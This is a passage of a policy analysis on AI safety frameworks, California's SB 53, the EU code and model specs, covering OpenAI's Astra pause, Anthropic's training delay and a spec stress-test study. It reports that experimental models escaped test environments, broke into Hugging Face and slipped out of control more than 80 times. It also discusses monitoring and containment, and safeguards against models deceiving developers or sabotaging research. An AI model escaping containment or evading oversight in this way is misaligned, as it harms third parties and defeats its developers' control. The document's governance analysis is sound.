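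Almost sixteen months later, a model reached that point before OpenAI had updated the framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It introduced stricter security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

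It is debatable whether the framework required this much or even more. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt did not apply and that it had paused some of the work as a precaution. But if uncertainty was enough to trigger the duty, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards, rather than only the work that fell short of its new controls.

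The duty is also weaker than it appears, because the halt ends once the company specifies the safeguards. Larch could end it by writing an adequate standard over a weekend. A separate provision would still require Larch to build safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but Larch would decide when they were sufficient. A company that hasn't written its standard in advance has to write it when a delay is most expensive.

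OpenAI also had a reason to slow down that was unrelated to thresholds. A few weeks earlier, during testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the new urgency to the breach, the evidence on Astra and rapid progress in the company's research. The dates and scope of the measures help separate these causes.

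| Measure | When it began | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in research runs where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | By 18 August | Mainly the breach, since Sol was only at the High threshold |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new controls | 7 August | The Critical threshold |
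| Monitoring whenever Astra used tools | 7 August | The Critical threshold |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | By 18 August | Both |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | Both |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also acknowledged substantial delays to its research. On 18 August many of its Astra workloads were still on hold, and it was moving safety research to the new environments first.

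The two measures specific to Astra are reasonable evidence that the threshold changed what OpenAI did, because the company singled out one model based on its test results and gave it extra protection before release. But any company would probably tighten security after one of its models had broken into another company, and OpenAI might have taken special care with its strongest hacking model even without a framework. The framework may have mattered most by defining danger in advance, so staff didn't have to argue from scratch about whether Astra's results were serious.

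OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after deciding that the model was Critical and 27 days after the company's first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. This is consistent with the framework, which permits the release of a Critical model once the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders don't know the original launch date, so they can't tell how much of those 27 days was a delay caused by the restrictions.

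### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would also revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were theoretical, although OpenAI had revised it substantially in April 2025. The company wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment.

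The existing text did have a gap there. It required protection against a misbehaving model at the High cyber threshold, but only before large-scale internal use. It covered earlier stages of development if OpenAI forecast that a model might already pose a severe risk, so protection at those stages depended on accurate forecasts. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model.

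Most of the changes OpenAI has announced make its safeguards stricter, although replacing rules just as they begin to apply looks suspicious. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and it did not invoke the marginal-risk clause to justify weaker safeguards in either of its August statements. Its account of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised by stage, from containing models during research to protecting the public after release. But OpenAI could tighten monitoring and containment while making its duty to halt vaguer. The revision will have weakened the framework's most important provision if OpenAI can no longer identify a result that would oblige it to stop.

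### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, nine months after it had dropped its general commitment to pause. News reports disagreed about what it had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in the release of its latest model, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a delay in training the next one. The essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from which both quote, describes three separate decisions:

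- **Training.** Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended.
- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.
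- **Internal use.** It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The six-week delay applies to training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, gives the new start date as January instead of November. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow.

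Anthropic's current policy probably did not require the postponement. The policy commits the company to a delay in two situations, and Amodei cited neither in the passages reported. One of them requires a clear lead, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic seems to have paused by choice, which its policy allows in other situations.

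The release pause is closer to how a framework is supposed to work, because Anthropic found a safeguard inadequate and held models back until it could improve the safeguard. But Anthropic publicly explained the pause by referring to the standard it believes more capable models need, not to a particular clause of its policy, so it is unclear whether the policy caused the pause or managers would have paused releases anyway.

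Anthropic also had reasons to want good publicity. Its shares had begun trading eleven days earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters that day, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei was also campaigning for legislation to slow AI development and presented the company's measures as first steps towards it. The shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, which weakens the assumption that investors always punish caution, though it doesn't show why Anthropic acted.

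Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen something less expensive. Anthropic would also find it awkward to reverse these changes quietly.

Critics doubt that the delay achieves much. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimated effect is small partly because Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all".

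Lifland thinks a less prominent part of the announcement could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland's model suggests that if the company did this throughout the period when AI was taking over its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic hasn't promised to continue that long.

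These estimates measure only how much time the delays would gain, but Anthropic also wanted to improve security before training began. If the company uses the six weeks to make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Outsiders will need to know what security changes the company made by January to judge whether it was.

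The delay is also weak evidence of what Anthropic will do next time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A binding commitment would matter most when managers don't want to pause, but the November decisions came from a chief executive who had been arguing for a slowdown since September.

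Evidence about such decisions may improve. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If these evaluators can also see how managers reach decisions, they may learn whether anyone cites the policy when it is inconvenient.

### Originators and later adopters

The best-documented changes in conduct come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This seems to support the view that a transplant's success depends on the recipient, because all three had experienced testers and had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, when most of the industry had not yet promised to adopt them.

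But they also build some of the most capable models, so they would reach dangerous thresholds first even if every company were equally well prepared. This is probably the main reason they were the ones to act in 2025.

The wording of the frameworks also makes the comparison harder. Some later adopters may have no changed decisions to report because their frameworks rarely require any. Naver's and NVIDIA's frameworks, for example, lack capability thresholds, according to METR.

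The explanation that originators reach thresholds first should become less convincing over time. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap has not widened, some later adopters have probably built models about as capable as those that triggered stronger safeguards in 2025. They should face the same biological risks, although they may argue that similar models are already public and that their own add little risk.

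xAI is the most informative exception because it reached a threshold early. It released Grok 4 even though the model exceeded the cyber thresholds in its draft framework. That is what one would expect from a recipient that was poorly prepared or mainly wanted to look responsible. But it is a single case involving a draft, and xAI did add filters against biological and chemical weapons.

The originators' track records suggest that preparation is not enough. OpenAI had worked with its framework for more than two and a half years when Astra approached the Critical threshold, but it still had not updated the rules for such a model. Its experienced staff also misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, by contrast, postponed training even after weakening the text of its framework. At both companies, what leaders were willing to do seems to have mattered at least as much as what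 the framework required.

Cautious conduct may also spread without any copied text. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is weak evidence because it is one executive's account of his own strategy. The order of events in 2026 doesn't show who influenced whom. Axios reported that when OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour. Amodei then called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic announced its training delay three months after OpenAI's slowdown.

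The comparison only slightly supports the receptivity view. Differences in the models' capabilities explain most of the contrast in 2025, and xAI is the only later adopter known to have exceeded a threshold it had proposed for itself.

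## What changes when a statute requires a framework

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity, but no law specifically punished the breach. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The European Union has set similar requirements in a code of practice that developers can sign.

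In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis of SB 53. The State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill, because it relies mainly on transparency.

### What SB 53 requires

*California § 22757.12*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model in internal use will evade human oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk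 assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model.

The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about compliance, unless it made those statements reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

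If an AI company promises that outside biologists will test every new model, then releases one without that test, California could seek a fine under SB 53. If the company had promised only that it "may consult outside biologists where appropriate", skipping the test would probably not be a violation, because SB 53 requires companies to describe their outside testing but doesn't set a minimum amount.

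Much of the law came from the companies' own frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that many developers already followed. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so what companies do will continue to shape what the law requires.

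However, the legislature left conditions for halting development or release out of the ten topics. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before a release, but it doesn't have to name any result that would stop the release.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in some other way. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

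Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the framework's risk tiers must be measurable, based on what a model can do, and set in advance. Developers still choose how much risk is acceptable. Larch could choose a lenient limit, but it couldn't loosen the limit after seeing Heron's results. It should release Heron only if every systemic risk (a severe, large-scale risk) is within the limit. The European code therefore includes a condition for halting releases, which SB 53 lacks.

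| | Voluntary practice | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Company decides whether to have one | Write, follow and publish one | Create, implement and update one |
| Thresholds | Company's choice, sometimes vague | Describe how the company sets them | Measurable, and fixed in advance |
| Acceptable risk | Company's choice | Company's choice | Company's choice, made before the release decision |
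| Halting a release | In most frameworks | No required condition | Required if a risk exceeds the limit |
| Changes | At any time | Justify material changes within 30 days | Keep the framework up to date |
| Sanction | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation | Recalls and other measures under the AI Act |

The borrowing has also gone in the other direction. METR (2025) based an example framework mainly on the European code and released it into the public domain. Developers can now copy a template containing ideas that started in company policies and were later adopted in the code.

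### Two documents instead of one

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the laws by writing a second document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, and designates it as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

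Larch has good reasons to keep the documents separate. The legal duties depend partly on how much computation a developer used to train a model, so they might not cover a dangerous model that Larch trained with little computation. A voluntary policy can cover that model, and it also lets Larch try out rules that no legislature has considered.

But the separation also means that California can enforce fewer promises. Anthropic had written that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after the law took effect, the company removed the general commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. It explained the change at length, but the 30-day rule probably didn't require an explanation, because it covers only the statutory framework. A false statement about the voluntary policy could still be illegal, since SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer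 manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's two documents show which provisions the company carried into the enforceable text.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Biological thresholds | "High" and "Critical" | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words |
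| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Weaker safeguards because of a competitor | Allowed under conditions | No such provision |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No release while risk is unacceptable, but no explicit duty to halt development |

In some respects the newer text is stricter. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower because OpenAI took it from California's law. OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework, but it returned as "harmful manipulation" because of the European code. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers to monitor it after release. That looks like a gap because the code requires measurable tiers, though the full version for European regulators may contain more.

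The voluntary framework's instruction to "halt further development" has no direct equivalent in the statutory text. There, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it might not otherwise. This is a much weaker promise. Neither SB 53 nor the parts of the European code that CSET describes required the stronger one.

### The incentive to write vaguely

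A fine gives a company a reason to follow its framework and to make the framework easier to follow. Suppose Larch has promised a laboratory study that would cost $500,000. If it skips the study, it has a one-in-five chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million, so skipping it would cost $200,000 on average. The fine alone wouldn't persuade Larch to do the study, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit might. If Larch rewrites the promise to say it will do such studies "where appropriate", the chance of a fine might fall to one in fifty and the average cost to $20,000. Raising the maximum fine would strengthen both incentives.

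A fine could also make companies reluctant to find that a model is dangerous. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the required safeguards were so expensive. If those safeguards were in a statutory framework, a company that declared the threshold crossed could also be fined for any it lacked.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains some wording one would expect from a company worried about liability. It says that OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, but describes this as past practice rather than an obligation. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. Other passages are specific, such as those in which OpenAI describes encrypting its model weights and promises to decide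 every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models in the EU.

This is moderate evidence that legal liability discourages firm promises, because OpenAI left its clearest duty to stop out of the text that California can enforce. But it may have written only what the laws required and kept everything else where it was. xAI and Google DeepMind also replaced specific promises with vaguer ones in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

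Evidence from other companies is mixed. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is weak evidence about the effect of fines, because the commitment was in a voluntary policy. Google DeepMind's April revision made some rules firmer and others looser. The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, so the laws seem to have made frameworks longer and more complete, but it isn't yet clear that they have made the promises firmer.

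### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattack. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

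OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, a reading it had explained in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already had the best results in the world on tests of independent work. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

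The dispute is a small example of what Legrand would expect, because people disagreed about what the same words meant. If the framework had been voluntary, OpenAI would have had the final say on its meaning. Under SB 53, a court could decide, but only if the attorney general sued, and that office declined to say whether it was investigating. No penalty appears to have followed.

The case also illustrates why ambiguous wording is useful to a company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considered the alleged violation especially embarrassing because, in his view, SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

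Less than four months later, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which doesn't contain the disputed requirement. If the same disagreement arose now, California would find it harder to argue that the clause was legally binding. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to escape the clause, since Anthropic had separated its documents before anyone alleged a violation.

### The breach that the law didn't cover

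SB 53's next difficulty was its scope. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these events triggered a duty under the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

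On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

The request would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so it would disadvantage OpenAI less than acting alone would. Its definition of a serious incident is also narrow, covering only model conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If Heron took over Larch's own servers, that wouldn't count, although the separate request for better security might make such a takeover less likely.

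California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August without waiting for an amendment, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

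The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court finds that OpenAI did not follow its policies, this will be a clear case of decoupling. But the complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53's penalty clause. The attorney general therefore relied mainly on general laws that were available before any statute required a framework.

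OpenAI's statutory framework might have been difficult to use. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. In one sentence that does seem relevant, OpenAI states that it runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing network traffic. But a company could do this and still build a flawed environment that a capable model could escape.

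The case supports a criticism that the advocacy group ARI made before the law took effect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the complaint, even OpenAI did not know in July that it had lost control of its models until Hugging Face told it.

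### Later laws and the Carnegie report

Other states copied the approach anyway. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws are legal transplants in the ordinary sense, and they spread quickly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane welcomes them on OpenAI's behalf as steps towards a common baseline. OpenAI had already proposed in June that Congress write the state rules into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

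*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed guide to SB 53 so far. It appeared in November, a little over a year after the law passed, and covers how to implement the law, so it doesn't settle whether companies have complied. It supports letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims, and treats the level of detail that frameworks need as a choice California still has to make. It also calls for better outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports on the risks of internal use. Such moves could spread a shared understanding of the law among companies and regulators.

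A federal bill from July 2026 would deal with vague frameworks more directly. According to a summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger further duties. Larch could then no longer avoid a full evaluation by calling Heron's successor a minor update. Minimum requirements would also limit how far a company could weaken its promises to avoid fines. But they would preserve the most important protective function only if they included conditions for halting.

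### Findings about imposed rules

SB 53 is quite unlike the imposed laws in transplant research because California took its rules largely from the companies it regulates, whereas a colonial power usually brought rules from its own legal system. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had used frameworks for about two years before the law took effect, so Berkowitz and colleagues would probably consider them familiar with its principles. The transplant effect should be a greater problem at companies that write a framework only because a statute requires one. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups yet.

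Research on externally dictated transplants suggests that recipients will do what the outside authority can easily check. That fits the first year fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI published their statutory frameworks, which anyone can confirm, while the serious dispute over conduct concerned tests that outsiders couldn't see. The history of Responsible Care also suggests that a sanction works better when someone routinely measures performance, but SB 53 added a sanction without providing for that measurement.

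Teubner's account of legal irritants fits these events best. The law led two companies to split their policies into enforceable and voluntary documents. A breach then exposed a gap in the law, and a company that had opposed the law asked the state to extend it. Probably nobody planned this sequence. It supports his theory only modestly, because the theory allows for so many outcomes.

SB 53's penalty clause has been little used so far, but that could change. Japan's duty of loyalty came into use partly because shareholders began to sue. Under SB 53, however, neither Hugging Face nor a member of the public can sue for the penalty, so its use depends on a single public office.

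## Whether model specs can be copied

Governments pushed companies to write safety frameworks, but for years hardly anyone pushed them to publish model specs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their specs in the public domain, so Larch could take either text, change the company's name and use the result to train Heron. Specs still spread more slowly than frameworks, which suggests that writing the document isn't the hard part.

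### Who publishes a model spec

Anthropic published an early model spec in May 2023, a list of 58 principles in about 1,200 words. Anthropic borrowed many of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, the sources included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the principles behind Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. One principle instructs the model to prefer the answer that most promotes freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood". In the Universal Declaration, brotherhood is a standard for how human beings should treat one another, but Anthropic deliberately used it to choose between two chatbot answers, a greater change of purpose than in most legal transplants.

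OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, and by 2025 it had grown to about 28,000 words. The spec ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of a developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Default guidelines come last, and developers and users can override them.

Few companies followed OpenAI in publishing a detailed model spec. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found no detailed spec from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Anthropic's 2023 list was still its only public version, and the institute couldn't tell what text Anthropic's current models used. Eighteen months after first publishing its spec, OpenAI was the only one of the eight with a detailed one. Safety frameworks had spread faster, from one company to twelve in about seventeen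 months.

Specs became more common in 2026. In January, Anthropic replaced its list with a constitution about as long as OpenAI's spec. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and asked for comments (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft has 37 pages and is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Anthropic uses the same word, but this is weak evidence that the two documents share any text.

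Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, a Safe AI Forum paper, that frontier developers "from around the world" have begun to publish model specs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American, so the practice has apparently spread beyond these three.

### Why free text spread slowly

Copyright was probably never much of an obstacle to the spread of safety frameworks, so putting a spec in the public domain removes only a minor barrier. Anyone can borrow the idea of a capability threshold without copying protected text, and companies did so without waiting for a public-domain licence.

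A more likely reason is that no summit set a deadline for specs, as the Seoul summit did for frameworks.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European code must now give regulators a spec. They must report the principles their model should follow, how the model should rank them, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts). *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the purpose of this information is to help the EU's AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards are appropriate. A company can meet that purpose without publishing anything. Some of the six companies without a public spec in 2025 may therefore have had a private one, and specs may have been more common than the slow spread of published ones suggests.

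Companies also have a reason to keep a spec private, because outsiders can check it more easily than a framework. Larch might apply its framework a few times a year, in meetings that no outsider attends. Heron would have to follow its spec in every conversation, and any user who noticed a departure could post a screenshot. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) chose OpenAI's models to check against their developer's own rules because no other detailed spec was public. OpenAI's models therefore had their violations listed, while competitors that had published less avoided this. This fits the view that companies avoid promises outsiders can catch them breaking, although a company might also stay silent because it hasn't decided what it wants.

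OpenAI's spec would suit some developers badly. It assumes that OpenAI's rules always rank above other instructions, but when a developer lets people download its model, as DeepSeek does, they can retrain it to remove the developer's rules. This helps explain why such a company might not copy OpenAI's spec. It is a weaker explanation for having no spec at all, because a spec could still set the behaviour of the version that people download.

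Companies writing specs have also had less help than those writing safety frameworks. Kembery and colleagues find little independent guidance on writing specs, whereas METR collected extracts from frameworks and wrote templates. Even a perfect spec template would save a company only the easiest part of the work, because a spec has no effect on a model until the company trains the model to follow it.

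### What has to travel with the words

Managers can apply a framework as soon as they have read it, but Larch has to train its models to follow a spec before the spec has any effect. The Future of Life Institute describes how the two leading publishers of specs have done this.

Anthropic's original method has two stages. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and Anthropic trains it on the improved versions. Then the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows the principles better, and Anthropic uses those choices as rewards in further training. At OpenAI, people use the spec to rate answers. OpenAI also teaches its reasoning models to read the spec and reason about it before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment.

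Either way, Larch would need training data in the form of conversations that apply the rules. It would also need graders, people or AI models that judge which answers comply, and staff who can decide hard cases and explain the decisions to everyone else, including the graders.

A test question from Zhang and colleagues shows why the graders matter. A user has a board meeting in half an hour and wants a paragraph stating, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Suppose Larch's copied spec tells Heron to be honest and to help users pursue their own goals. One grader rewards Heron for writing the paragraph, since the user is an adult and asked for it. Another rewards Heron for adding a warning, since nobody can guarantee the saving. Both interpretations are reasonable, and with enough training Heron will learn whichever one Larch happens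 to reward.

Donors publish some of this material. OpenAI keeps a public history of its revisions and releases a set of difficult prompts for measuring whether a model complies, and Larch could use both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new worked examples in the latest version have obvious answers and don't teach a model, or a human reader, what to do when the decision is hard. If he is right, Larch would learn less from the examples, because hard cases are where a recipient most needs to know how the donor thinks.

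Even the donor can fall short of its own text. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the version it published on 29 October 2026, and it is trying new training methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). If OpenAI has not succeeded with its own staff, data and graders, Larch is unlikely to succeed with the text alone. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (Chan) recommends that developers report both how they get models to follow a spec and how far they succeed. Such reports would help outsiders judge compliance and give recipients some of the information that the spec leaves out.

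### A stress test of twelve models

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence so far on how much a spec's wording settles. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. The models also wrote variants in which the user clearly leaned towards one value, because people who have already made up their minds are harder to answer. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 requests, and the main comparisons used about 300,000 of them.

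They then collected answers from twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, an AI model scored how strongly every answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). The disagreement score was

D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value, across the models' scores

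The researchers counted a disagreement score of 1.5 or more as high. Disagreement would be exactly 1.5 if six of the twelve models strongly favoured a value, scoring 6, and the other six were neutral, scoring 3.

Most of the twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, but twelve models make 66 pairs, so this figure is less striking. The requests were designed to be difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary conversations.

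The part that covers only OpenAI's five models is more useful for the question of copying, because OpenAI trained them all to comply with the same spec. Three AI graders, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each read the whole spec, a request and an answer, then judged whether the answer complied. "Flagged" in the table means that a majority of the graders found an answer non-compliant or ambiguous.

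| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | All five models passed | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a separate comparison, all five models failed on 0.7 per cent of requests where they largely agreed and 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues think such failures often point to a fault in the spec. If the rules are clear, at least one of five very different answers should be acceptable. If none is, the spec may contain incompatible requirements. The researchers read examples and found principles that contradicted each other.

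The statistics alone don't prove this, since five models from the same company could share a bad habit that a clear spec forbids. Reading individual cases is therefore important to the argument, and it also revealed a different problem. On some requests, the models took very different approaches and all passed, so the spec gave no guidance on which was better.

The graders often disagreed too. Any two of them reached the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 48 per cent agreement. How disputes were settled also had a large effect. Among the requests with the most disagreement, the share on which all five models failed rose from 9.7 per cent to 49.4 per cent if one grader's objection was enough to count as a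 failure.

The researchers attribute much of this to different interpretations of the spec's principles and wording. Larch could therefore copy a spec, use a new grader, and end up with training quite different from the donor's, at least in hard cases. Legrand would recognise the result, since three models found different rules in identical words. But he would attribute the differences to culture, and the study can't separate the companies' cultures from the quirks of their models.

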